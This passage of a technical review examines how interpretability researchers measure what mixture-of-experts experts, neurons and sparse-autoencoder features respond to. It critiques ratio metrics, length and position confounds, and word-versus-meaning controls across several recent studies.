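The logit rises by 2 in every row, yet the contrast ratio ranges from about 2 to 118. Shifts of different sizes can also give the same ratio. A shift of only 1 in the mean logit (from −1.3 to −0.3) would raise the selection rate from 0.05 to 1.07 per cent, which is also a 22-fold increase.

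Response ratios have the same problem. If removing the digits lowers three experts' mean logits by 1 each, from starting values of 4, 2 and 0, their response ratios are 0.86, 0.32 and 0.06. A researcher might conclude that the first expert responds to the subject and the last to digits, although the edit lowered both mean logits by the same amount.

Low selection rates are normal for experts. In a layer that runs 8 of its 256 experts on each token, the average selection rate is 3.1 per cent, and training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Most experts in such a layer therefore run rarely enough that a moderate shift in the logit produces a large ratio, and a search that ranks experts by their ratio will favour those that rarely run on the comparison texts.

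The mean routing weight is no more reliable if it counts tokens on which the expert did not run as zeros. This mean equals the selection rate multiplied by the mean weight at selected tokens. If selection rises 22-fold and the weight at selected tokens rises from 0.12 to 0.15, the mean routing weight rises 27.5-fold, almost entirely because of selection.

A neuron that replaces negative values with zero also has a cut-off, and its mean activation can rise even more steeply than an expert's selection rate. If a neuron's output were the amount by which the invented logit exceeds 2, its mean would rise 47-fold between the two conditions in which the expert's selection rate rises 22-fold. However, many recent models use smoother functions for their neurons. Where a neuron does have a cut-off, it is fixed, whereas an expert's cut-off is the score it has to beat at that token, which depends on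 the other experts.

Researchers should therefore report gate logits and both selection rates beside any ratio. They need the logits at every token, including those on which the expert did not run, because selection removes the low values. In the example, the mean logit at selected tokens rises only from 2.37 to 2.80 when the overall mean rises from 0 to 2.

If a model's logs contain only the selections, a researcher can roughly estimate the shift by converting each selection rate into the number of standard deviations between the mean and the cut-off, then subtracting. For 2.3 and 50 per cent, these distances are 2 and 0, which recovers the shift of 2. For 50 and 97.7 per cent, they are 0 and −2, again giving 2. The method assumes normally distributed logits, equal spread in both sets of texts and a fixed cut-off. The last assumption is the least likely to hold.

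### When the competitors change

The router selects an expert if its logit is higher than the k-th highest logit among the other experts in the layer. The difference between the two is the expert's margin:

margin = the expert's logit − the k-th highest logit among the others

In the earlier example with four experts, a rise in Expert C's logit alone lowered Expert B's margin from 0.5 to −0.1, so B stopped running.

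An input ablation can have the same effect. Suppose removing the digits leaves an expert's mean logit at 0 but changes the logits of other experts, which set the score it has to beat. If that score falls from 2 to 1, the expert's selection rate rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent, a response ratio of 7. If the words that replace the digits raise other experts' logits and the score rises to 3 instead, the selection rate falls to 0.13 per cent, a response ratio of 0.06.

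Exactly k experts run on each token, so the selection rates in a layer always add up to k, and one expert's rate can rise only if others fall. If removing digits lowers an expert's selection rate, a researcher has to check whether that expert's logit fell or a competitor's rose. When an expert's logit is near the cut-off, even a slight change in wording can switch the expert on or off, which is another reason to compare the ablation with a sham edit.

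A raw logit can mislead in the opposite way. If an edit raises the logits of all 256 experts by 1, the same experts still run. With a softmax, their routing weights don't change either, because the extra factor of e cancels. (Some routers use a sigmoid instead, as *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) notes, and their weights may change.) It is therefore better to subtract the layer's average logit at each token, or to report the margin as well.

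Li, Jin and colleagues use "top-k margin" for a different quantity, the gap between the strongest and weakest selected experts. This gap indicates how clearly the router ranks the experts it selects for a token, but not how close any particular expert is to the cut-off.

### Expert 114

*Expert 114*, an independent report posted on Zenodo in June 2026, shows what can happen to a large ratio under closer examination. The report has not been peer reviewed and is apparently by the software developer Jeffrey Shorthill, whose first names appear in the name of the account hosting its code. It studies one expert in layer 14 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 40 layers, each with 256 experts, of which 8 run on each token. It proposes the label "inhabited self-examination" for this expert, meaning text in which a speaker examines its own inner workings from the inside.

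The original evidence was a routing weight 21.68 times as large on such text as on other text. The report now attributes this figure to top-k inflation and mentions it only in a footnote. As the invented example shows, a ratio of about 22 can come from a logit shift of either one or two standard deviations.

The replacement is a measurement without a cut-off. The gate logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, so the researcher could estimate the weights by least squares from enough pairs of vectors and logits. These weights define a single direction, and each text has a position along it. The average positions of self-examination texts and control texts with similar vocabulary differed by 3.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the two groups did not overlap. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify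 about 2.6 per cent of each group at that distance.

The matched vocabulary makes it unlikely that a few telltale words explain the gap. The report also describes tests that separate the response from several other explanations:

- the topic of the text;
- grammatical person, such as "I" or "it";
- whether the text affirms or denies something;
- safety and refusal behaviour;
- entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token.

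According to the report, Expert 114's activity depended on whether the text examined the model's own interior, and how intensely. A rock and a thermostat scored higher than a cat, which counts against the idea that the expert responds to descriptions of sentient beings. The report calls the expert a "register detector" and says it is not evidence of machine experience. A register is a way of writing, so even if every control is sound, this label places the expert somewhere between surface form and meaning. Forcing the expert to run did not by itself produce self-examination text, so the report treats the expert's activity as a sign of the register rather than a demonstrated cause of it.

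The separation of 3.88 is much better evidence than the original ratio because it measures a difference in the router's score relative to the score's ordinary spread. But it comes from generated texts, which may share stylistic habits even after their vocabulary is matched. An independent replication would be stronger evidence than the size of the effect.

### Does the label carry over to another model?

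The label does not fit Expert 114 in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model from the same family. That expert seems to respond to computer science, and a control that increases Expert 114's response in the smaller model reduces it in the larger one.

This is unsurprising, because swapping two experts in a layer, along with their router weights, would not change the model's output. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, describe expert numbers as arbitrary for this reason and reorder them before drawing the routes that tokens take through a model. The failure at number 114 therefore shows that the label is not tied to the number, but the larger model may still have a similar expert elsewhere.

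To find out, a researcher has to run the same texts through the larger model, search all of its experts for the closest match regardless of number, and test that match on new texts. *Expert 114* describes Expert 48 as a candidate that still needs validation.

An expert in one model may have no single counterpart in another, because the other model could divide the same topics among its experts differently. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, took the 20 learned features that best predicted the selection of each expert and grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. In the deepest layers they tested, an expert's 20 features were spread over an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert for one topic would have all 20 in a single cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. The experts are more coherent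 than chance but far from having one topic each, so a label such as "self-examination" or "finance" probably covers only part of what an expert does.

Lasy and colleagues also argue that the penalty for uneven use pushes the router to spread each topic over many experts if the texts that the model processes together in one training step cover only a few topics. This argument depends on small training batches, though, and OLMoE's contained 4 million tokens, enough for texts on many subjects.

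### Length and position

Averaging over a whole text can create a false response even when the measure itself is sound. Shorthill ran into this before the work on Expert 114 and described it in a post for the online forum LessWrong in March 2026. The post is about routing entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its shares over n experts:

routing entropy = −(sum of p_i · log₂ p_i) / log₂ n

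Routing entropy is 0 if one expert has the whole share and 1 if all shares are equal. In DeepSeek R1, average routing entropy rose with prompt complexity over 168 prompts at 12 levels of complexity, with a rank correlation of 0.84, and two other models showed the same pattern. But the complex prompts were also longer, and token count predicted entropy slightly better, with a correlation of 0.88. When Shorthill measured entropy only at the last token of each prompt, the correlation with complexity fell to 0.02, and Shorthill then discarded the conclusions of ten experiments.

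LessWrong's moderators marked the post as below their quality bar for writing about AI, so its figures may be unreliable, but simple arithmetic shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the entropy is 0.5 at the first 20 tokens of any prompt and 0.9 at every later token. The average is then 0.70 for a 40-token prompt and 0.86 for a 200-token prompt, although the entropy at the last token is 0.9 in both.

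Shorthill's explanation is that entropy increases with position in any prompt. If it kept increasing, the last token of a long prompt would have higher entropy than the last token of a short one, but the correlation of 0.02 gives no sign of that. An early rise followed by a plateau fits the figures better. Measuring only the last token does not hold position constant, because that token comes later in a longer prompt.

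Matching the prompts' lengths is a better remedy, and Shorthill's next experiment used 30 pairs of prompts in which both versions had the same number of tokens and differed in one word ("this system" or "a system"). Routing entropy differed between the two versions in all five models on at least one of two measures, the average over all tokens or the value at the last token. The difference remained significant in three models after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. Changing "this paradox" to "a paradox" in texts that were not about AI had no clear effect in the one model tested, DeepSeek V3.1. Equal length rules out the original error but does not show what the remaining difference means.

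Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025) provide stronger evidence on position in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*. They trained a classifier about as simple as a router to predict a token's position in a 256-token sequence from the vectors at OLMoE's first mixture-of-experts layer.

| What the classifier had to predict | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the sequence | 91.7% | 50% |
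| Which quarter | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which sixteenth | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| The exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Odd or even position | 49.9% | 50% |

A router could therefore detect roughly how far into a text a token is, though it may not use this information. Bershatsky and Oseledets also found that nearby tokens activate the same experts more often than they would under random selection, but nearby tokens usually share a subject too, so the overlap could reflect either subject or position.

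Ye and colleagues tested more directly what information routers can use. A gate logit depends only on the directions in a token's vector that the router gives some weight, so they split each vector into a part that affects the logits and a part that cannot. In all six models they studied, the part that cannot affect routing contained most of the information about position. The difference between the two parts was largest in the middle layers.

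This suggests that position affects routing less than the classifier's accuracy might imply, at least in the middle of a model. But some of the difference probably arises because the router uses a much smaller part of the vector than it ignores. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so each router can use at most 64 of the 2,048 dimensions, or 3 per cent. Those dimensions could hold much less information about position than the rest, yet enough to change which experts run.

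Hu and colleagues divided texts into five equal parts and counted the tokens that activated "driver" experts, their term for experts whose routing scores strongly affect the model's output. These tokens were most common at the beginning. However, texts tend to begin with different words than they use in the middle. On exam questions, the tokens the researchers associate with driver experts include "what" and "how", which often open a question, so the experts may be responding to these words rather than to their position.

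A direct test would be to put the same sentence after neutral passages of different lengths and record the gate logits at each word of the sentence. Changing the passage also changes the context, so each length would need several passages to separate the effect of position from the effect of the preceding text.

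## What have controlled tests found in neurons and learned features?

Ait Hou and Hwa suggested that a neuron may seem to combine two meanings of "bank" when it only responds to the word. To test this, they used pairs of sentences that vary the word and its meaning independently. They took the sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the dictionary sense of each word, and chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses.

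| Pair | Illustration | Same word? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word, same sense | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | yes | yes |
| Same word, different sense | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) | yes | no |
| Synonyms | "bank" (lender) and "lender" | no | yes |
| Unrelated words | "bank" (lender) and "kick" | no | no |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of all feed-forward neurons in a layer at the last token of the target word. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated.

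The pairs ranked in the order shown in the table in all nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion). Activations were more alike when two uses shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

### How much of the overlap comes from the word?

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the comparison in a ratio:

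R = (same word, different sense − synonyms) / (same word, same sense − unrelated words)

R is positive if the word contributes more than the meaning, and 1 if the word accounts for everything. If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds s, then R = (w − s) / (w + s). The word's share of the overlap, w / (w + s), is therefore (1 + R) / 2 rather than R, which makes values between 0 and 1 easy to misread.

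| Model | R in the first layer | Word's share | Lowest R in any layer | Word's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.735 | 87% | 0.290 | 65% |
| BERT | 0.662 | 83% | 0.209 | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.686 | 84% | 0.250 | 63% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.913 | 96% | 0.288 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.911 | 96% | 0.250 | 63% |

On this reading, the word accounts for most of the overlap even in the layers where meaning matters most. The shares assume that the effects of word and meaning add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction was below 0.04 in every model and call it small, but the effects are also small. In LLaMA-2-70B, where R averaged 0.45, it differed by only about 0.09 between unrelated words and the same word in the same sense.

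The design probably also understates the role of meaning, because it compares exact matches in wording with synonyms, which seldom match exactly in meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had suitable synonyms, although the other 156 gave similar results in the comparisons that did not need synonyms.

Some effect of the word is unavoidable, because every occurrence of a token enters the first layer as the same vector (apart from any information about position). Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R for these input vectors, and got values between 0.71 and 0.89. In six left-to-right models, R was higher in the first layer than in the input, but by less than 0.1. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the network amplifies the effect. But R was already below its input value in the first layer of BERT and ELECTRA, and it fell below that value in the second layer of GPT-2. The figures fit a simpler account, in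 which a token's vector starts out representing the word and the layers gradually add context.

How much shared words inflate counts of polysemantic neurons depends on what is counted. Among the pairs of inputs that made neurons look polysemantic in this dataset, about 57 per cent shared a word, though this figure applies only to words with several senses. When Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the expected effect of the word from a standard polysemanticity score for GPT-2, only 10.4 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic lost that status, on average over the layers. They regard this percentage as a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

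### Sense-blind features

Some features learned by sparse autoencoders are sense-blind, even though the autoencoders are meant to separate meanings that share neurons. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32 per cent of the features active for a word were sense-blind in GPT-2, and 19 to 36 per cent were in Pythia-410M. Increasing the number of features in the GPT-2 autoencoder from 32,000 to 128,000 hardly helped. In layer 5, for example, the share was 24.1 per cent with the smaller set and 25.7 per cent with the larger one.

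These percentages may overstate how many features respond to word form. A feature counts as sense-blind if it is active for both senses of a word and its mean activations for the two senses differ by less than half a standard deviation. A feature that is active on nearly all inputs will often meet this condition. The paper's main example, feature 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2, was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is clearly wrong or at least very incomplete. But "word form" is a doubtful label too, because a feature that responds similarly to 232 words does not identify any of them.

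A separate test on neurons avoids this problem. It selects neurons that respond consistently to one word and much less to others, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of these word detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. This is better evidence that many neurons respond to a particular word regardless of its meaning.

### Removing the sense-selective neurons

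Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its mean activations for the two senses differ by more than two standard deviations. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons in any layer met this condition.

Some of those neurons may have met the criterion by chance. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3 per cent of neurons would pass with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the dataset, even if none distinguished the senses. With ten sentences, close to the average, about 0.03 per cent would pass. For words with few sentences, the group called sense-selective could therefore include many neurons that do not distinguish the senses.

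To check whether the neurons matter to the model, the researchers replaced their activations at the target word with the dataset average. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons per group spread over all layers. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
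|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons selective for a sense mainly harmed predictions for that sense. The paper measures specificity as the absolute difference between the two columns. The average specificity of the two sense-selective groups is 6.6 times that of the sense-blind group.

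The random group weakens the result for sense A. Replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.64, while replacing the neurons selective for sense A changed it by 0.55 in the opposite direction, so a change of that size is not remarkable in itself. The effect for sense B is much more convincing because it is about four times as large as any effect of the random group.

In another measurement, GPT-2 told the senses apart with 73 per cent accuracy. Replacing the sense-selective neurons lowered that accuracy by 8 percentage points, while replacing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as replacing matched groups of neurons did, but in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

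These results all concern groups of neurons, and what is true of each neuron may not be true of the group. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the sense of 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. It was right 88.3 per cent of the time using all of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons and 83.6 per cent using only sense-blind ones. Unless one sense of each noun was much more common than the others, neurons that are individually sense-blind must together carry a good deal of information about the sense.

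### Inserting the tokens that accompany reasoning

A whole style of writing, such as step-by-step reasoning, has no single word that a test can hold constant. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers have looked for "reasoning features" by selecting learned features that are more active on these steps than on other text. But written reasoning is full of expressions such as "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so this method would also select a feature that responds only to "wait".

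In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove such labels wrong. They compared two collections of written reasoning, one about mathematics and one about general questions, with ordinary text from the Pile. They cut the texts into 64-token pieces and measured a feature's response to each piece as its highest activation at any token. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they kept the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text.

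They then found the tokens at which each feature was most active, and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text. They tried several methods:

- adding three tokens at the beginning, spreading them through the text, or replacing random words with them;
- inserting two pairs of neighbouring tokens, or one group of three;
- inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

A feature that responds to reasoning should not activate on a web page with "wait" inserted three times, because the page still contains no reasoning. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. These models cover 14 of the 22 combinations tested. The percentages are of the 100 candidate features in each combination, and the sizes are in standard deviations.

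| Largest increase after insertion | Average share of features | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | 26% | 10–55% |

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidate features responded to the tokens to some extent. Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised the response by an average of 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations. These increases are large compared with the differences between reasoning and ordinary text that had made the features candidates, which averaged 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the combination.

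The share of features that followed the tokens may be somewhat too high. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the insertion method that had the largest effect, which gives every feature several chances to be counted as following the tokens. They also compared the altered texts only with the untouched originals. Inserting three unrelated tokens as a control would show how much of the increase comes from disrupting the text. Such disruption matters most for the small increases and is unlikely to explain the large ones.

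Even a large increase shows only that the tokens are sufficient to activate the feature. The feature might also respond to reasoning that contains none of them, just as a unit might respond to either digits or finance. The test rules out the claim that the strongly affected features respond only to reasoning, but Ma and colleagues say that their results leave open the possibility of features that mix cues with some aspect of reasoning.

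### Rewriting the reasoning

A second test covered up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination, 248 in all. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated a feature most and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fitted the proposal but contained no reasoning, and it counted if the feature's activation rose above half of its highest value on the original examples. The second was real reasoning reworded without changing its content, and it counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that value. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

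None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many were active on openings such as "Let's break down" or on formal textbook phrases such as "We are given".

It is hard to say how much this adds because the test is so demanding. A model that can try for ten rounds and sees the activations each time might find counterexamples for almost any feature, including a correctly labelled one. Running the same search on features with a well-established meaning would show whether any can pass. Gemini also made the final judgement itself, and a rewording it rated as faithful may have lost a step of the argument.

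The 64-token limit also matters because a stretch that short may contain an opening phrase and little reasoning, so the test would miss a feature that responds only to longer arguments. This may be why *Beyond Token Scale* reached a different result. It found that features trained on whole passages still detected reasoning after the surface cues were removed.

### Why a sparse autoencoder might prefer the cue

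Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect cue features. They describe the model's internal vector for a piece of reasoning as a fixed cue of size a along one direction, plus variation of typical size b spread evenly over m other directions. The variation represents the many ways to word and arrange the same argument.

To make a sparse autoencoder use few directions, developers often add a penalty for every amount it uses. In the simplified model, a penalty of strength λ reduces each amount by λ/2 and sets any amount smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 directions of variation, and λ is 0.5. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The variation is only about 0.1 in each direction, well below the threshold of 0.25, so nearly all of it disappears. Their theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the variation (measured by its squared size) that survives:

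share ≤ √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

Here u is 2.5, so at most 1.4 per cent survives, compared with 56 per cent of the cue.

The argument shows how an autoencoder could keep "wait" and lose the reasoning even if the model represents both, but it does not show that this happens in practice. It assumes that reasoning has no stable direction separate from the cue, and it leaves out how autoencoders learn their directions.

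The same reasoning might apply to financial text. Digits are much more uniform than text about company accounts, so a model could learn a digit feature more easily than a finance feature.

### Sentences and strings of non-words

Neuroscientists have long located the brain areas that support language by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same materials on 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words, such as "umly" and "goving".

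The researchers recorded the vector each layer outputs at the last token of the text and treated every number in it as a unit. These units are not feed-forward neurons, and a model like Llama 3 8B has 131,072 such units. The researchers defined the model's "language network" as the 1 per cent of units that were most reliably selective for sentences.

Sentences and non-word strings have the same number of items, but they differ in nearly everything else:

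- Sentences consist of common words, which are often single tokens, while the tokeniser usually has to build non-words from fragments.
- The last token therefore tends to come later in a non-word string, and is often a fragment that rarely ends a word.
- Sentences contain "the", "of" and other grammatical words.
- Each word in a sentence is easier to predict from the words before it.
- Only the sentences have a meaning.

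A unit that merely distinguishes the end of a familiar word from an unusual fragment could rank high on this contrast.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested the selected units on new texts in four conditions, which separate some of these differences.

| Text | Beginning of the example | Real content words | Grammar | Sentence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The speech that the politician prepared | yes | yes | yes |
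| Scrambled words | In because new robbery soon every | yes | no | no |
| Sentence with invented words | After the bonter melivered the perlen | no | yes | no |
| Scrambled non-words | Was during cusarist fick prell pront | no | no | no |

The units responded like the human language areas, which respond most to real sentences, less to the two intermediate conditions, and least to scrambled non-words. Familiar tokens alone cannot explain this pattern, because scrambled words also consist of familiar tokens. The units also responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters than to sentences, so orderly text is not enough to produce their strongest response.

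Still, only the first condition has sentence meaning, and it is also the only one that combines real words with grammar. Its higher response could therefore come from meaning or from the predictability that grammar and familiar words produce together. Grammatical nonsense made of real words, such as "the speech drank the quiet meeting", would help separate the two. "Language-selective" is a fair name for these units if it isn't taken to mean that they respond to what a sentence is about.

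In ten models, the researchers switched off the selected units, between 0.125 and 1 per cent of all units, and tested the models on grammar and language understanding. Switching off even 0.125 per cent clearly lowered performance, with an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing 1 per cent, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool". The selected units are therefore important to the models' output. But units that distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones may well be important too, so the damage doesn't show which difference between sentences and non-words the selected units respond to.

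The same study includes a contrast with much tighter controls. To find units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs, it compared stories in which a character holds an outdated belief with stories in which a photograph or map shows an outdated scene. Both kinds are ordinary prose with a similar plot. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only four of ten models, while removing the language units had a consistent effect in all ten. The tighter controls may not explain the weaker result. With only ten stories of each kind, many of the top-ranked units could have been there by chance, and the models also had to answer harder questions.

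### The same content in several forms

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small independent study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, comes closest to testing digits. It uses 688 short texts grouped into 241 sets, and the texts in each set express roughly the same content in two or three forms. One set consists of "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Others pair Python code with a description of it, or a message containing emojis with a plain version.

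The study ran these texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and looked for learned features that were "specialists" in each form of each topic. Specialists were strongly active on many texts of that kind and few texts on other topics. The study then compared the top five specialists for different forms of the same topic, measuring overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

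| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of the top five specialists | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms with no specialist in common | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Overlap of the 20 most active features | 18.9% | 60.3% |

Two lists of five features have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two. A typical pair of forms therefore shared one or two specialists. The study concludes that specialists respond to form, since the lists would have an overlap of 1 if specialists depended only on meaning.

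However, two lists of five features drawn at random from thousands would almost never share any, so an overlap of 0.15 is well above chance. Part of the mismatch may also be noise, since the five top specialists for "8-3" and similar texts might differ even between two halves of those texts. Comparing the top five from each half would show how much of the mismatch is due to form.

The study's second approach used all the learned features together. In GPT-2 Small, texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.503, compared with 0.137 for texts on different topics. For Gemma, the figures are 0.825 and 0.695 in the summary but 0.93 and 0.80 in the discussion, a gap of 0.13 in both cases. The study's interpretation is that there are two tiers, in which the most selective features follow form while the whole representation groups texts by meaning.

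The apparent grouping by meaning is uncertain. Different forms of a text often share words, as "omg that's so funny" and "That's very funny" do, and shared words alone would make their representations similar. Four of the seven categories (formal, conversational, social-media and non-English text) are also defined by style or language rather than subject, so texts that cluster in them may be clustering by form. The results for mathematics and Python are more relevant to grouping by meaning, though even those texts are only a few words long.

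### The missing digit test

No published study seems to have removed the digits from ordinary texts, kept the rest, and measured how much of a single neuron's or learned feature's response remains. Gurnee and colleagues' test for digit neurons scores activations on unedited texts, and Wilam's calibrated profiles compare uses of the same token in code.

The arithmetic texts in the LessWrong study replace digits with words, but changing "8-3" to "Eight minus three" also replaces the minus sign and turns a formula into a phrase. The study compares lists of features rather than measuring one feature's response to both versions, so it gives no response ratio. Even if it did, a large drop would not show whether the feature had responded to the digits or to the notation of arithmetic.

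## Do experts follow tokens or meaning?

Researchers disagree about what makes a router select one expert over another. Early work concluded that the choice depends mostly on the token itself. Some later studies report that a word's routing changes with its meaning, and others report that experts perform narrow tasks such as closing brackets. Some researchers doubt that human labels describe experts well.

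### The claim that routers sort tokens

In 2024, the team behind OpenMoE, an early family of open mixture-of-experts models, described "context-independent specialization", in which the router sends a token to much the same experts whatever text it appears in. According to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), the OpenMoE team found no coherent routing pattern across topics, languages and tasks, but did find specialisation in particular tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs. The team behind Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, also reported in 2024 that it saw no obvious pattern by topic.

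We would expect this in the first layers, before attention has added much context. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that routing in gpt-oss-20b does depend on context. They placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about programming. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday and a medical context showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues guess that the OpenMoE models had not been trained enough.

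One word and one sentence are limited evidence, but the researchers also shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts. This kept every token and destroyed most of the context. The routers became less confident, meaning that the largest share they gave to any expert fell. If routing depended only on the token, the shares would have stayed the same.

Lasy and colleagues measured how well tokens alone predict an expert's selection. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, they listed the 100 tokens that occurred most often when the router selected it. They then predicted that the expert would run in a new passage if any marked token was on the list. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision P (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall R (the share of real cases found):

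F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The token lists scored 0.30, only slightly above the 0.26 for always predicting that the expert runs. That baseline is 0.26 because 15 per cent of the test passages were positive. However, a list of frequent tokens probably consists largely of words such as "the", which occur with most experts. A list of tokens that are unusually common for one expert would be a fairer test.

Including the previous token raised the score to only 0.31. But when a language model described each expert from its frequent token pairs, predictions from these descriptions scored 0.42, the same as predictions from descriptions based on whole passages. Two neighbouring tokens may therefore contain much of what such descriptions capture.

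### One word in two senses

Olson and colleagues varied words and meanings separately, as Ait Hou and Hwa did for neurons. They tested two models each from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families.

Their first experiment used 1,000 sentence pairs from WiC (Words in Context), where both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, as in "you must carry your camping gear" and "he carries your camping gear", while in others one sentence uses a different sense, as in "sound carries well over water". They prompted the model to define the word in its context, and ended each prompt with the start of an answer that repeated the word.

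Their second experiment kept the context fixed and changed the word, using SWORDS, a collection of word substitutions. For example, in "My last show was glorious", they replaced "glorious" with either the near-synonym "splendid" or a word with a different meaning, "notable".

They counted how many experts the router selected in both versions. Since two random selections also share some experts, they corrected for chance:

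score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here N is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number that run on each token, and o is the number that the two selections share. Random selections share k²/N experts on average, which gives a score of 0, and identical selections give 1. Mixtral runs two of eight experts, so sharing one of the two gives 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 runs eight of 256, so sharing four of the eight gives 0.48. Both pairs share half their experts, but Mixtral's score is lower because that overlap is more likely by chance.

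The formula assumes that the router uses all experts equally often. Real routers use some experts more than others, so a score above 0 does not by itself show that two words have anything in common. Comparing the two conditions is more reliable because the same baseline applies to both.

In all six models, expert overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same (p < 0.001 for WiC, p < 0.0001 for SWORDS). But the effects were small, with scores differing by roughly 0.06 or less when averaged over layers. For DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would mean that the two selections share about half an expert more, out of eight.

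The differences were larger in the middle layers and tended to increase with model size, although Llama 4 Scout showed a strong effect for its size. It is hard to know whether size is the cause, because there were only six models and they also differ in training and number of experts.

In WiC, some of the effect may come from the surrounding words. The two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense both contain "your camping gear", and the sentence with the other sense doesn't. A router that responded to these context words and ignored the meaning of "carry" would also produce higher overlap for the same-sense pair. SWORDS rules this out by keeping the context constant. Its two substitutes can still differ in frequency or in how the tokeniser splits them, but the two experiments have different weaknesses and their results agree, so a real effect of meaning is likely.

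Olson and colleagues also describe a learned feature in DeepSeek-R1 that is active at "wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt" while the model reasons. The router mostly sends tokens with this feature to a small set of experts. These words are not similar in form, so the routing may reflect uncertainty, but this is a case study with no control condition.

### The same output token from different experts

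Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, sampled 64 answers to each problem and compared routing at points where the model produces the same token in every answer, such as the marker that ends the answer. Their measure, the weighted Jaccard similarity, is the sum of the smaller of the two routing weights for each expert, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one answer gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and B 0.3, and another gives A 0.5 and C 0.5, the similarity is 0.5 / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.33.

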